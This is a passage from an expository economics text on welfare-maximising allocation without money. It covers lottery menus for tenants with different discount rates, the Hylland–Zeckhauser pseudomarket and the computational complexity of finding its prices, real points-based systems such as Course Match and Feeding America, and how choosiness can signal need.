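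The range of weights for which the first-best is incentive compatible can be narrow. With discount rates of 0.5 and 1, the weight on patient tenants must be between about 0.507 and 0.525, so equal weights fall just outside this range. With equal weights, the first-best gives patient tenants the block from 0.72 to 2.39 years, which is slightly too late. They value this block at 0.473 and the impatient tenants' lottery at 0.500, so they would claim to be impatient.

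### The shape of the second-best

The office could choose any two distributions over all the dates, which is too many to search. Ortoleva and colleagues reduce the problem to two numbers in a few steps.

They first show that the office should never give impatient tenants dates between those of patient tenants, which they call an inverted spread. Suppose patient tenants hold some chances of a flat today and of one in two years, while impatient tenants hold chances of a flat in one year. With discount rates of 0.5 for patient tenants and 1 for impatient ones, a patient tenant is indifferent between the one-year flat and a gamble with a 38% chance of today's flat and a 62% chance of the two-year one. An impatient tenant values the gamble at 0.46 and the one-year flat at 0.37, so a trade would make the impatient tenant better off and leave the patient one no worse off.

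The trade also gives no tenant a new reason to switch lotteries. Patient tenants value the two sides of the trade equally, so each lottery is worth as much to them as before. Impatient tenants like their own lottery more than before and the patient tenants' lottery less.

This has several consequences:

- The two types never share a range of dates. If they did, some of the impatient tenants' dates would lie between earlier and later dates of the patient tenants, which is an inverted spread.
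- Pooling, which gives everybody the same lottery, is therefore never optimal.
- Every patient tenant gets a flat. Getting nothing counts as the worst possible date, so if some patient tenants got nothing, either impatient tenants would hold dates in between or patient tenants would want to switch.
- The two types are never both indifferent between the lotteries. If they were, everyone would be equally happy with a mixture of the two, and so pooling the same flats would also be optimal, which is impossible.

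The next step is to show that patient tenants take every flat in a single unbroken block. An inverted spread is already ruled out, so the only possible gaps are flats that nobody uses. At least one type strictly prefers its own lottery to the other's, so the office can slightly improve the other type's lottery before anyone switches. If impatient tenants have the strict preference, the office can move some patient tenants from later flats into the gap. If patient tenants have it, the office can move into the gap impatient tenants who would have waited until after the block. Welfare rises in both cases, so an allocation with a gap is not the best.

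Finally, the office may refuse some impatient tenants even though flats are available, but no other kind of waste can be optimal. It never gives an impatient tenant a late flat while an earlier one stays empty. If it did, it could replace her late flat with a gamble between the empty flat and nothing, choosing the odds so that the lottery stays equally appealing to patient tenants. She would gain because she is more willing to gamble than they are.

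The second-best rule therefore always has the IPI structure. Patient tenants get all the flats from x₁ to x₂. Impatient tenants get those before x₁ and those from x₂ to some later date x₃, and may face some chance of getting no flat. x₁ determines x₂, because the patient tenants' block must hold exactly 500 flats, and x₃ determines how many impatient tenants are refused. Only one combination of x₁ and x₃ is best. If two were equally good, tossing a coin between them would be equally good too, but the mixture would lack the IPI structure that every second-best rule must have.

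For discount rates of 0.5 and 1, the office moves the patient tenants' block about three weeks earlier, to 0.66–2.33 years, and houses everyone. It can offer this as a choice between two queues. One gives a flat at a random time between month 8 and month 28. The other gives a 40% chance of a flat in the first 8 months and a 60% chance of one between month 28 and month 40. Patient tenants are now indifferent between the two queues, so they are willing to choose the first, and impatient tenants strictly prefer the second.

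Average utility is 0.388 under pooling, 0.4074 in the second-best and 0.4075 in the first-best. Offering the two queues raises average utility by 5%, which is nearly all the gain that perfect information could achieve. To design the queues, the office must know how many tenants of each type there are and how they discount the future, but not any individual's type. If it misjudged the numbers, too many people might choose one of the queues.

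### Who gains compared with pooling

Pooling seems fair, and it is incentive compatible because tenants have nothing to choose, but Ortoleva and colleagues point out in slides on their paper that it is the worst incentive-compatible way to hand out a given set of flats. If a menu has one lottery for each of the two types and people are willing to choose from it honestly, each type likes its own lottery at least as much as the other's. Pooling the same flats gives everyone an average of the two lotteries, weighted by the number of tenants of each type, so neither type can be worse off with the menu than with pooling.

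A type that is indifferent between the two lotteries is also indifferent between its own and their average, so it does as well as under pooling, while a type that strictly prefers its own lottery does better. The table shows this for four pairs of discount rates, with equal weights. Dates are in years, and the last two columns give each type's expected utility, first under pooling and then in the second-best.

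| Rates of P and I | P's dates, first-best | Who would switch under the first-best | P's dates, second-best | P's utility | I's utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 and 1.2 | 0.52–2.19 | nobody | 0.52–2.19 | 0.432 → 0.462 | 0.245 → 0.260 |
| 1 and 2 | 0.17–1.84 | I | 0.33–2.00 | 0.289 → 0.350 | 0.150 → 0.150 |
| 0.5 and 1 | 0.72–2.39 | P | 0.66–2.33 | 0.487 → 0.487 | 0.289 → 0.328 |
| 0.1 and 2 | 0.97–2.63 | P | 0.97–2.63 | 0.850 → 0.836 | 0.150 → 0.258 |

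With rates of 1 and 2, even patient tenants want a flat soon, and the first-best would start their block after only two months. Impatient tenants would then get 0.095, less than the 0.150 they get under pooling, so they would all ask for the patient tenants' lottery. The second-best delays the block until impatient tenants are just willing to take their own lottery, which gives them 0.150 again. In this case impatient tenants benefit from private information, because the office can't take early flats away from people who could claim to be patient.

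In the first three rows, nobody does worse than under pooling and somebody does better, each by her own measure. This holds however the office compares the two types' utilities. The office's choice of block does depend on that comparison, because both α and the assumption that a flat today is worth 1 to everyone affect it. In the last row, patient tenants do worse than under pooling, so the case for this allocation depends entirely on adding up different people's utilities.

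### Why an office might leave flats empty

The patient tenants in the last row have a discount rate of 0.1 and hardly mind waiting, while the impatient ones have a rate of 2 and lose most of a flat's value within the first year. The first-best allocation gives patient tenants the flats with waits of 0.97 to 2.63 years. Patient tenants value this allocation at 0.836 but the impatient tenants' lottery at 0.865, so the office has to make switching less attractive.

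One way is to improve the patient tenants' dates. If the office has to house everyone in the first 1,000 flats, it must move the block forward to 0.80–2.47 years. This takes early flats from impatient tenants, who value them highly, and lowers average utility from 0.5470 in the first-best to 0.5457.

A way that loses less utility is to make the impatient tenants' lottery worse in a way that matters only to patient tenants. An impatient tenant values a flat in three years and three months at about 0.0015, while a patient tenant values it at 0.72, nearly 500 times as much. Taking such flats out of the lottery barely hurts impatient tenants but makes it much less attractive to patient tenants. Under the second-best, about 4% of impatient tenants, or 20 of the 500, are refused a flat, and 20 flats they could have had stay empty. The patient tenants' block then stays almost where it was in the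 first-best, and average utility is again 0.5470, lower than in the first-best only in the fifth decimal place.

Ortoleva and colleagues give a formula for where the refusals should begin. Including a flat at date *x* in the impatient tenants' lottery has a net value of

h(*x*) = u_I(*x*) − *c*·u_P(*x*),

where *c* measures how much welfare it costs to stop patient tenants from switching. The office should include the flat only if h is positive. Here *c* is about 0.002, and h turns negative after 3.27 years, shortly before the last of the 1,000 flats becomes free. With discount rates of 0.5 and 1, *c* is about 0.015 but h stays positive for more than eight years, so the office refuses nobody. Refusals occur when patient tenants are very patient and the two discount rates are far apart.

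Patient tenants do worse here than under pooling, 0.836 against 0.850, because the office leaves empty 20 flats that they value and that pooling would hand out. Impatient tenants do much better as a group, rising from 0.150 to 0.258, although the office refuses some of them.

A public body would find it hard to defend turning people away while flats stand empty, and after the draw both the body and the people it refused would want to fill them. Ortoleva and colleagues accept that many offices can't refuse service, and find that the best rule keeps the IPI structure when everybody must get something, with poor service replacing refusal. In the example, the office does best by making about 22% of impatient tenants wait at least 4.6 years while it leaves earlier flats unused. This yields 0.5468, so most of the benefit remains even though everybody gets a flat. An office that may refuse people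 never gains from leaving earlier flats unused while assigning later ones.

### More than two types

Real populations contain many degrees of impatience, so suppose there are *N* types, ordered from the least to the most willing to gamble. If the office can observe each person's type, it can find the possible first-best allocations by working through the types in that order. The most cautious type gets one unbroken block of dates. The office then removes those flats from the list and gives the next type an unbroken block of what remains, which may lie on one side of the first block or surround it. It continues until everyone has a flat. Type *k* therefore gets at most *k* separate blocks, and there are at most 2*N* − 1 blocks in total.

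Ortoleva and colleagues prove that these are exactly the ex ante efficient allocations, and that each is the first-best for some set of weights. An allocation is therefore efficient if no good flat is wasted and no two types could gain by trading with each other. Trades among three or more types don't need a separate check.

Under a mild technical condition on the utilities, much of what holds for the second-best with two private types carries over to more types. There is still a unique best menu, no two types share a range of dates, and pooling is never optimal. The first-best is still incentive compatible for a range of weights. Two types could not both be indifferent between their lotteries, and more generally there is no cycle of types in which each is indifferent between its own lottery and the next type's.

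The ban on inverted spreads holds with two types because, when they trade, there is no other type that might switch lotteries. It does not carry over to three or more types, because the trade changes two lotteries that other types could also choose, and one of those types might then prefer a lottery it previously rejected. The best menu can therefore contain an arrangement that two types would like to undo. For the same reason, the second-best with many types cannot be described simply in terms of two dates.

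Ortoleva and colleagues also simulated populations of 2 to 10 types, using 100,000 random discount rates between 0 and 2. Welfare under the second-best was well above welfare under pooling for every number of types, and the levels changed little once there were several types. They note in their slides that an office can improve on pooling without finding the best menu, by dividing people into two broad groups and pooling within each. Another simple improvement is a market in which everyone starts with an equal share of all the dates and trades, though its outcome generally falls short of the second-best.

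### Fewer grades of goods

Earlier work shows why it matters to have at least three possible outcomes. Antonio Miralles's *Cardinal Bayesian allocation mechanisms without transfers* (2012) studies the best rule for two goods. Pereyra and Silva's *Optimal assignment mechanisms with imperfect verification* (2023) reports that if this rule may not waste anything, it allocates the goods at random whenever two people rank them the same way. With only two outcomes, a lottery is fully described by the chance of the better one. Everyone wants that chance to be as high as possible, so the office has nothing to offer in exchange for a lower one.

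Pereyra and Silva report that Dogan and Uyanik (2020) found that a wasteful rule can be optimal in a simplified version of Miralles's problem. If an office may withhold goods, getting nothing becomes a third possible outcome. The office can then offer a choice between the less popular good for certain and a gamble between the more popular good and nothing. People who care most about getting the more popular good choose the gamble. Refusing impatient tenants works in a similar way, but flats already come in many grades, so refusal is only sometimes useful.

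Miralles's full solution also covers people who rank the two goods differently. Tokarski describes it as a combination of lotteries, auctions and insurance that approaches a pseudomarket as the number of people grows. In the auction, people start with equal chances of getting the more popular good and use them to bid for the less popular one. A winner who bid only some of her chances may end up with both goods, so the rule can't be applied unchanged to flats or posts when each person may have only one.

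Hafalir and Miralles (2015), in *Welfare-Maximizing Assignment of Agents to Hierarchical Positions*, study the case where each person can receive only one good. A large population is assigned to top, middle and low posts, which everyone ranks in that order. Everyone values a top post at 1 and a low post at 0, but each person privately values a middle post at some amount *v* between 0 and 1. When good posts are so scarce that no incentive-compatible rule can guarantee anyone a top or middle post, the best rule sets a cutoff for *v*. People above the cutoff have equal chances of getting a middle post, people below it have equal chances of getting a top post, and everyone left over gets a low post.

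For example, suppose a quarter of the posts are top and a quarter are middle, and *v* is spread evenly between 0 and 1. The cutoff is then about 0.62. People above it have a 65% chance of a middle post, and people below it have a 40% chance of a top post. Someone at the cutoff is indifferent, since 0.65 × 0.62 ≈ 0.40. Average utility rises from 0.375 under pooling to 0.452, compared with 0.469 if the office could observe *v*. This rule is also best for an office that cares only about the worst-off type. People who see no value in a middle post expect a utility of 0.25 under pooling, while everyone expects at least 0.40 under this rule.

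These allocations follow the same pattern as the two queues for flats and the earlier allocation that sent one of three students to the middle school. People who mainly want to avoid the worst outcome get the middle of the range, and those who mainly want the best get a gamble between the best and the worst. Hafalir and Miralles show that the Boston mechanism and a pseudomarket with equal budgets both produce the optimal allocation when good posts are scarce in this sense. When there are enough middle posts for the people who value them most to be sure of getting one, the two rules differ, and which is better depends on how *v* is distributed in the population.

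Hafalir and Miralles simplify the problem by assuming three grades, so that one number describes each person's intensity. Ortoleva and colleagues allow any number of grades but assume that people can be ordered by their willingness to gamble. In practice, this assumption can fail. One patient might care greatly about being seen this week but not about which later date she gets otherwise, while another is indifferent among the early dates but must be seen within three months. Neither is more willing to gamble at every date, so the results about blocks do not cover them.

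All these results also assume that the office wants to maximise the welfare of the people it serves. An employer may care more about filling its posts. *Filling Positions Without Transfers* studies this aim for an organisation like the US Peace Corps, whose volunteers accept a post only if they prefer it to their other plans. The organisation cares only about how many people accept each post.

When volunteers rank the places alike, a single lottery for everybody can be the best rule, even if they differ in how much they care. Suppose that how much a volunteer cares is unrelated to how good her other plans are. Whether she accepts a given post depends only on those plans, so volunteers who care a lot and those who care little accept it equally often. If the organisation offers the two groups different lotteries, it can replace both with their average, and each post will still get the same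 number of volunteers. The argument also requires the distribution of the quality of people's other plans to meet a condition, as many common distributions do. If that condition fails, a menu of different lotteries can fill more posts.

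## Can a budget of points do the work of money?

To design the best menu of lotteries, an office must know how many people of each type there are and how they value the goods. In *The Efficient Allocation of Individuals to Positions*, Hylland and Zeckhauser (1979) proposed a scheme that doesn't need this knowledge in advance. Everyone gets a budget of artificial money, here called points, and spends it on chances of getting the goods. Points are worthless outside the scheme, so wealth gives no advantage.

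The idea came partly from a problem at Harvard College, which assigns first-year students to residential houses. Under a rule based on rankings, few students got their first choice. In 1977 the college switched to a rule that, like the Boston mechanism, gave priority to first choices. Administrators believed that many students then hid their true favourite if they expected it to be popular.

### How the scheme works

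The scheme has five steps.

1. Each person reports a von Neumann–Morgenstern utility for each good.
2. Each person gets the same budget, say 1 point.
3. A computer sets a price for each good. A 40% chance of a good costs 40% of its price.
4. For each person, the computer buys the lottery with the highest expected utility that she can afford, with probabilities that add up to 1. It adjusts the prices until the chances people buy of each good add up to the number of copies available.
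5. The office holds a single draw that gives everyone the chances she bought.

At least one good can always have a price of zero, so a person who runs out of points can fill the rest of her lottery with a free good.

In the earlier example of three students and three schools, students 1 and 2 value the schools at 0.8, 0.2 and 0, while student 3 values them at 0.6, 0.4 and 0. Suppose the schools' prices are 2, 1 and 0 points. One point then buys either a guaranteed place at school 2 or a half chance of school 1, with a place at school 3 otherwise.

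| | Half chance of school 1 | School 2 for certain | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students 1 and 2 | 0.4 | 0.2 | half chance of school 1 |
| Student 3 | 0.3 | 0.4 | school 2 |

Mixing these two options can't beat the better one, because the expected utility of a mix is an average of theirs. The two half chances add up to the one seat at school 1, student 3 takes the seat at school 2, and the remaining half chances fill school 3. The market therefore clears and produces the assignment described earlier, which is worth 0.4 to every student. Students 1 and 2 together spend 2 points on the seat at school 1, which is its price, and student 3 spends 1 point on the seat at school 2, which is also its price.

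Hylland and Zeckhauser also give a larger example, in which 21 people compete for three kinds of post, A, B and C, with seven places each. The prices that clear the market are 10/7 for A, 8/7 for B and zero for C. A budget of 1 therefore buys at most a 70% chance of A or an 87.5% chance of B. Among people who rank the posts A, B, C and value C at zero, those who value B at more than 80% of A buy chances of B, and the others buy chances of A. The three people who like C best get it for certain without spending anything. Nobody else is sure of a favourite post, but Hylland and Zeckhauser see nothing unfair in this.

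### Why there is no envy and no trade left to make

Everyone has the same budget and faces the same prices, so each person could have bought anyone else's lottery. Since she bought the one she liked best among those within her budget, she can't prefer another person's. The outcome is envy-free before the draw, although some people may envy what others received afterwards.

The outcome is also ex ante efficient, provided that each person chooses the cheapest of the affordable lotteries she likes best. To see why this matters, suppose Ann wants flat A, while Ben is equally happy with A or B. Flat A costs 2 points and B is free. Ann buys a half chance of A, and Ben, who has no other use for his points, does the same. The market clears, but Ben could give Ann his chance of A without being worse off. Under the least-cost rule, Ben takes B, the price of A falls to 1, and Ann gets A for certain.

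With this rule, the outcome is efficient. Suppose another table of probabilities made somebody better off and nobody worse off. The person who gains must get a lottery she couldn't afford, since otherwise she would have bought it. Everyone else must get a lottery that costs at least as much as their old one, since they would have chosen a cheaper lottery that was just as good. The new lotteries must therefore cost more in total than the old ones. But both tables allocate the same goods at the same prices, so their total costs must be equal, and no such table can exist.

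Hylland and Zeckhauser show that giving everyone an equal share of each good and letting people trade can fail. Suppose there is one post A and two posts B. Ann and Ben prefer A, and Cal prefers B. Each starts with a one-third chance of A and a two-thirds chance of B. If A costs more than B, Ann and Ben can't afford more of A than they already have, so nobody buys Cal's share of A. If A costs the same as B or less, Ann and Ben both want A for certain. No prices clear the market in either case. If each person instead has a budget of 1 point, prices of 2 points for A and zero for B clear the market. Ann and Ben each get a half chance of A, and Cal takes B and leaves his point unspent.

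### When it pays to misreport

The computer spends each person's points as she would spend them herself, so her only reason to lie is to change the prices. In a small market, this can benefit her. Hylland and Zeckhauser consider three people who all value the best of three posts at 100 and the worst at zero, but value the middle one at 90, 60 and 10 respectively. The second person's expected value is 53.3 if everyone is honest, but rises to 55.0 if she instead reports a value of about 77 for the middle post.

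Her report matters because the prices leave her indifferent between the top and middle posts, so whatever she buys balances the market. By overstating the value of the middle post, she raises its price. The first person can then buy less of it, and the second gets more. Her chance of the worst post falls from 42% to 36%, which is worth more to her than the small loss in her chance of the best one.

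Now suppose there are 81 people and 27 posts of each kind, and people's values for the middle post run from 90 down to 10 in steps of one. The person with a value of 60 is still the one whose purchases balance the market. But if she reports more than 61, the person with a value of 61 takes over that role, so she can barely move the prices. Hylland and Zeckhauser find that any misreport would now make her worse off. They also show that, apart from coincidences such as two people having identical utilities, the number of people with this kind of influence over prices is at most the number of kinds of post minus two, however many people there are.

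Later work cited in *Measuring the Welfare Gains from Cardinal-Preference Mechanisms in School Choice* (Eraslan, Fox and colleagues, 2022) confirms that the incentive to misreport vanishes as a market is copied many times over. Zhou proved in 1990 that no rule can be strategy-proof, be ex ante efficient and treat equals alike, so in small markets at least one of these properties has to be given up.

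### Efficient does not mean welfare-maximising

The pseudomarket achieves the highest possible total utility in the three-student example, but not in general. It doesn't compare one person's utilities with another's, so it can maximise their sum only by chance.

A market can also clear at several sets of prices, some of which are better for particular people. Eraslan and colleagues give an example with four sets of prices and lotteries. The one that follows the least-cost rule is efficient, but two others are also efficient and yield higher welfare. Eraslan and colleagues therefore propose that the office pick the market-clearing outcome with the highest welfare.

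Ortoleva and colleagues make it possible to measure what is lost when everyone has the same ranking. They add a market to their model of patient and impatient tenants. Everyone starts with an equal share of all the dates in use and can trade. Equal shares are equivalent to equal budgets here, and market-clearing prices always exist. The market outcome has the same IPI structure as the second-best. With more than two types, the most cautious type gets the middle dates, the next type gets the dates just before and after them, and so on outwards.

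With discount rates of 0.5 and 1, patient tenants get the flats with waits of 0.57 to 2.24 years. If the last flat in use is free and each budget is 1 point, a flat today costs about 3.6 points, a flat after seven months about 2.0, and a flat after 27 months about 0.26. Average utility is 0.4068 in the market, compared with 0.3880 under pooling and 0.4074 in the second-best, so the market achieves 97% of the possible gain over pooling. The table repeats this calculation for the four pairs of discount rates used earlier. Each utility column lists pooling, the market and the second-best, in that order.

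| Rates of P and I | P's dates in the market | P's utility | I's utility | Share of the second-best gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 and 1.2 | 0.53–2.20 | 0.432, 0.459, 0.462 | 0.245, 0.262, 0.260 | over 99% |
| 0.5 and 1 | 0.57–2.24 | 0.487, 0.510, 0.487 | 0.289, 0.304, 0.328 | 97% |
| 1 and 2 | 0.41–2.08 | 0.289, 0.323, 0.350 | 0.150, 0.172, 0.150 | 92% |
| 0.1 and 2 | 0.49–2.15 | 0.850, 0.877, 0.836 | 0.150, 0.190, 0.258 | 72% |

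Both types gain from the market in every row. The second-best often gives the whole gain to one type, and in the last row it makes patient tenants worse off than under pooling. A market that starts from equal shares can't make them worse off, since they could refuse to trade and keep their 0.850.

Ortoleva and colleagues find that the gap is widest when patient tenants are very patient. This is partly because the second-best may then leave some impatient tenants without housing, which the market never does. But the gap remains large even if the office has to house everyone. The market performs well in the other three rows. An office unwilling to compare different people's utilities may prefer the market despite the gap, because the case for it doesn't depend on such comparisons.

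### Finding the prices

Hylland and Zeckhauser used a fixed-point theorem to prove that prices that clear the market always exist, but the proof doesn't provide a fast way to find them. The obvious method is to raise the price of any good that too many people want. But this can increase demand for that good, because each person's chances must add up to 1. Suppose a person values goods A, B and C at 1, 0.9 and 0, and their prices are 2, 0.2 and 0. With a budget of one point, she buys a 44% chance of A and a 56% chance of B. If the price of B rises to 0.5, she can afford only a 33% chance of A, so she buys a 67% chance of B.

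Hylland and Zeckhauser reported that trial and error had worked in all their examples, and described a slower method that always gets close to an efficient outcome. Computer scientists have since asked whether any method is fast in every case, and the answer depends on how exact the prices must be.

Exact prices cannot always be written as fractions. *Exploring the Tractability Frontier of Hylland–Zeckhauser Models* (Panageas, Shein and colleagues, 2026) cites a market with five people and five goods in which every utility is 0, 1/2 or 1, but every exact solution includes an irrational price. *Settling the Complexity of Hylland–Zeckhauser Equilibria* (Liu, Tao and Yan, 2026) proves that finding an exact solution is as hard as finding an exact Nash equilibrium of a three-player game (formally, the problem is FIXP-complete). This is true even if the office needs only the table of probabilities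 and not the prices.

An office could accept an approximate solution instead. If utilities run from 0 to 1, then in an approximate solution with error ε, each person spends at most 1 + ε points and gets an expected utility within ε of the best she could get with 1 point. The goods must still clear exactly. The relevant complexity class is PPAD, which contains problems that always have a solution but have no known method that is fast in every case. A problem is PPAD-hard if a fast method for it would give fast methods for every problem in the class.

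Researchers first proved that the approximate problem is PPAD-hard when the allowed error shrinks as the market grows. *Hardness of Approximate Hylland-Zeckhauser Equilibria* (Braverman, Liu and colleagues, June 2026) extended this result to a fixed error, assuming the PCP-for-PPAD conjecture. The conjecture concerns circuits whose gates feed back into one another, and it implies that finding values that satisfy nearly all of the gates is as hard as finding values that satisfy all of them. OpenAI has since proved the conjecture, so, as Liu and colleagues point out, the hardness at some fixed error no longer depends on any conjecture.

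Panageas and colleagues show that the problem is hard even with only three utility values, such as 0 for a bad flat, 1/2 for an acceptable one and 1 for a good one. If each person has only two values, one for good flats and one for bad, a fast method finds an exact solution.

For the general case, Liu and colleagues give a fast method with an error of about 0.076, down from 0.37 in an earlier version. On a scale where a person's favourite good is worth 1 and her worst is worth 0, switching to another lottery that costs 1 point would gain her no more than the equivalent of a 7.6-percentage-point better chance of her favourite. This guarantee covers markets of any size. The fixed error at which the problem becomes hard must therefore be smaller than the method's error, unless every problem in PPAD has a fast solution, but nobody has found where the boundary lies.

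Finding a table that is exactly efficient and envy-free is PPAD-hard too, even without prices, as Tröbst and Vazirani (2024) show in *Cardinal-Utility Matching Markets*. *On the complexity of Pareto-optimal and envy-free lotteries* (2023) shows that a fast method exists if the number of people is fixed. It also shows that finding the efficient and envy-free table with the highest welfare is NP-hard. Braverman and colleagues leave open whether finding an approximately efficient and envy-free table is hard.

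The problem becomes much easier if the office relaxes one of the two requirements, efficiency or no envy. Tröbst and Vazirani study a rule based on Nash bargaining, which in its basic form maximises the product of people's expected utilities. A fast version gives an efficient table in which nobody values another person's lottery at much more than twice her own. The office can instead require no envy but not efficiency. Eraslan and colleagues point out that finding the envy-free table with the highest total utility is a linear program, a standard problem that computers solve quickly. Every pseudomarket outcome with equal budgets is envy-free, so this table yields at least as much total utility as any such outcome. However, some people might still be able to gain by trading.

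The hardness results all describe the worst case, and their proofs use markets built to be difficult. Real markets often have many people but few kinds of good, and Panageas and colleagues cite exact methods that are fast when the number of kinds of good, or of kinds of preferences, is fixed. Eraslan and colleagues computed pseudomarket outcomes for 964 students and 11 schools in Seattle. The hardness results therefore don't rule out pseudomarkets of practical size, but they do mean that an office can't promise in advance that its software will find accurate prices for every possible set of reports. The office should check each solution for leftover envy and overspending.

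### People who do not maximise expected utility

The scheme assumes that people compare lotteries by expected utility. In experiments, people often violate one of von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions, that a preference between two lotteries stays the same when both are mixed in the same proportion with a third. Becker, Brandt and Rammohan (2026), in *Efficient and Envy-free Random Assignment Beyond Expected Utility*, study how much of the scheme still works without this condition, and even when preferences form cycles. They assume only that preferences don't jump when probabilities change slightly, and that if a person finds several lotteries at least as good as some other lottery, any mixture of them is also at least as good as that lottery.

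Prices that clear the market still exist, and equal budgets still prevent envy, because everyone can afford everyone else's lottery. But the outcome is only weakly efficient, meaning that no other table would make everyone better off. The proof of full efficiency fails because a person may now be indifferent between the best lottery she can afford and another affordable lottery that isn't among her best.

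In an example from Becker and colleagues, two people rank three goods in the order A, B, C. The third person prefers B to A and A to C but is indifferent between B and C. In the market she gets an equal chance of B and C, which she finds no better or worse than any other lottery, while each of the others gets A with probability 1/2 and B and C with probability 1/4 each. If she took C for certain, she would be no worse off, and the others would be better off sharing A and B. But she would then envy them, and Becker and colleagues prove that no assignment in this example is both efficient and envy-free.

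Such cases require unusual preferences. For a broad class of preferences that includes expected utility, Becker and colleagues show that a mild extra condition restores full efficiency. This condition holds whenever a person's preferences between the goods themselves contain no cycles.

Their result also applies when people report only rankings. Suppose each person prefers one lottery to another if, when both are drawn independently, it is more likely to give her the better good. With these preferences, an efficient and envy-free assignment always exists. Probabilistic serial, however, often produces an assignment when a different one would be better for everybody.

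### Points in use

Eraslan and colleagues noted in 2022 that hardly anyone had run the 1979 scheme, even in computer simulations with invented data. But two large systems in the United States use artificial money in other ways.

The first assigns university courses. A student needs a whole timetable, and if she held separate chances of getting ten courses, the draw could leave her with classes that clash. In 2011 Eric Budish proposed a design in which students buy complete timetables instead of probabilities, so there is no draw at the end. *How to Use Prices for Efficient Online Matching* (Highsmith, 2026) contrasts this design with the original. With equal budgets, if two students want the last seat in a course above all else, any price is either low enough for both or too high for both. Budish therefore gives students slightly different budgets and allows small errors in filling the courses.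 If a student envies another's timetable, removing a single course from it would end her envy. As in the 1979 scheme, the incentive to misreport disappears in large markets.

The Wharton School, the University of Pennsylvania's business school, adopted a version called Course Match in 2013 to replace an auction in which students bid points for courses. Students rate each course and can say that two courses are worth more or less to them together than separately. A computer then searches for prices, and later steps remove any overbooking. Braverman and colleagues report that a version of this problem is also PPAD-complete, but Wharton solved it for about 1,700 students and up to 350 courses a semester.

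Budish and his co-authors reported that student surveys showed large gains in satisfaction and perceived fairness after the change. In an earlier experiment, Budish and Judd Kessler had Wharton students compare the timetables that the two systems would give them. Students generally preferred those from the new system, which also produced less envy. But students made mistakes in reporting their preferences, which reduced the benefits, and they found it harder to report intensities than rankings.

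The second system distributes donated food from Feeding America, a national charity, to more than 200 regional food banks. The charity used to offer each load to the food bank at the front of a queue, which was ordered largely by the weight of food each had received relative to its need. In that queue, a pound of potatoes counted the same as a pound of pasta, even for a food bank that already had plenty of potatoes from local farms. In 2005 the charity switched to an artificial currency called shares, which food banks use to bid for loads in daily auctions. Food banks that serve more poor people receive more shares. The charity then redistributes the spent shares among all the food banks.

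Canice Prendergast, an economist who helped design the system, estimated that the change made the food worth 21% more to food banks, or about $115 million a year. Food banks chose very different food from what they had received before and got more of it from nearby.

Unlike participants in the 1979 scheme, food banks in this system bid for actual loads instead of probabilities, can win many loads, and have budgets that depend on need. They can also save shares for later. In the 1979 scheme leftover points are worthless, so people spend them even if they hardly need any of the goods, and their purchases show only how they value one good relative to another. A food bank can save its shares while its shelves are full and spend them when it runs short, so its bids also show how much it needs food now compared with later, which a market held only once can't reveal.

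## How can a rule reach those in greatest need?

No menu of flats can separate people with the same relative values, but an office can still send more flats to needier people on average if need is correlated with something that choices reveal. Tokarski studies one possibility, choosiness. Someone about to lose her home may accept a flat anywhere, while someone with a decent home may want to move to only one neighbourhood. If needier people are less choosy in this way, an option that appeals to flexible people will reach those in need. Needier people can also be choosier. For example, a family may insist on a school with a bilingual programme because its child has an unusual need for it.

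### Choosiness as a sign of need

Suppose 1,000 people apply for 200 flats, 100 in the North building and 100 in the South building. Half of the applicants are flexible. They value a flat in their favourite building at 10 and a flat in the other at 8. The other half are choosy, and value a flat in their favourite building at 4 and a flat in the other at 0. In each half, equal numbers prefer North and South. The values are on a common scale of need that the office chose. The office can't tell which applicants are flexible.

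The simplest menu has one lottery for each building, and each person enters one. Everyone enters the lottery for her favourite building and has a 20% chance of winning. Flexible people get 100 flats worth 10 each and choosy people get 100 worth 4 each, for a total value of 1,400.

The office could add a third lottery for people who will take either building. It gives them a 13.3% chance of a flat in each building, while the chance in each single-building lottery falls to 13.3%. Flexible people prefer the third lottery, which is worth 2.4 to them, compared with 1.33 for a single building. Choosy people gain nothing from it because they don't want a flat in the other building. Flexible people now get 133 flats with an average value of 9, and choosy people get 67 flats, so the total value rises to 1,467.

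The result depends on how much the choosy people need a flat:

| Value of the favourite to a choosy person | Total value, two lotteries | Total value, three lotteries |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1,400 | 1,467 |
| 6 | 1,600 | 1,600 |
| 8 | 1,800 | 1,733 |

The third lottery moves 33 flats from choosy people to flexible ones, who value them more. But half of the 133 flexible winners get the building they like less, which is worth 2 less to them. Flexible people would gain by swapping chances with one another, so the allocation is not ex ante efficient. In the last row, flexible people still have the greater need, but the difference is too small to make up for this loss.

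Tokarski's own example has the same structure. About half of the people value both goods at close to 1. The rest value one good at anything between 0 and 1 and the other at almost nothing. The best menu offers a small amount of either good alone, or a bundle of both with a larger total amount.

In another of Tokarski's examples, people's values for the two goods are spread evenly and independently between 0 and 1, and the menu of single goods is best. People who are nearly indifferent between the goods and people who want only one of them both value their favourite at two thirds on average. Since flexible people don't value their favourite more on average, a bundle would give people goods they like less without reaching those in greater need.

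Tokarski gives an exact condition for two goods in equal supply, when swapping the names of the goods would not change the distribution of people's values. Let V₁ be a person's value for her favourite and V₂ her value for the other good. Her flexibility is V₂ / (V₁ + V₂), which runs from 0 for someone who wants only one good to 1/2 for someone who is indifferent. The menu of single goods is best if and only if, for every cutoff *z* from 0 up to 1/2,

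average of [V₂ − *z*(V₁ + V₂)] among people with flexibility of at least *z* ≤ (1 − 2*z*) × average of V₁ among everyone.

The left side is proportional to these flexible people's average gain from a bundle that leaves those exactly at the cutoff indifferent to it. The right side is proportional to the value of the extra goods the bundle uses, which the office could otherwise add to the single-good options. When *z* is just above zero, the condition compares flexible people's average value for their second choice with everyone's average value for their favourite. The third lottery helps in the first row of the table, where these averages are 8 and 7, but not in the last row, where they are 8 and 9.

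A simpler condition is enough to make the menu of single goods best, namely that people's average value for their favourite never falls as they become choosier. With more than two goods, the corresponding condition is that, among people with the same favourite, those who value it more tend to value the other goods less relative to it. Tokarski shows that this holds, for example, when each person's values are drawn independently from a uniform or truncated exponential distribution.

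The menu of single goods is often best because the office has few alternatives. Tokarski proves that it is the only incentive-compatible allocation that is also ex ante efficient. Every departure from it either throws goods away or gives some people mixtures, which appeal to flexible people, so the office has no way to favour choosy people. An equal-budget pseudomarket also produces this menu, so it maximises welfare whenever the menu does. When each person can receive only one good, the results assume that goods are too scarce for any option to guarantee one, as in many housing lotteries.

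### Groups the office can recognise

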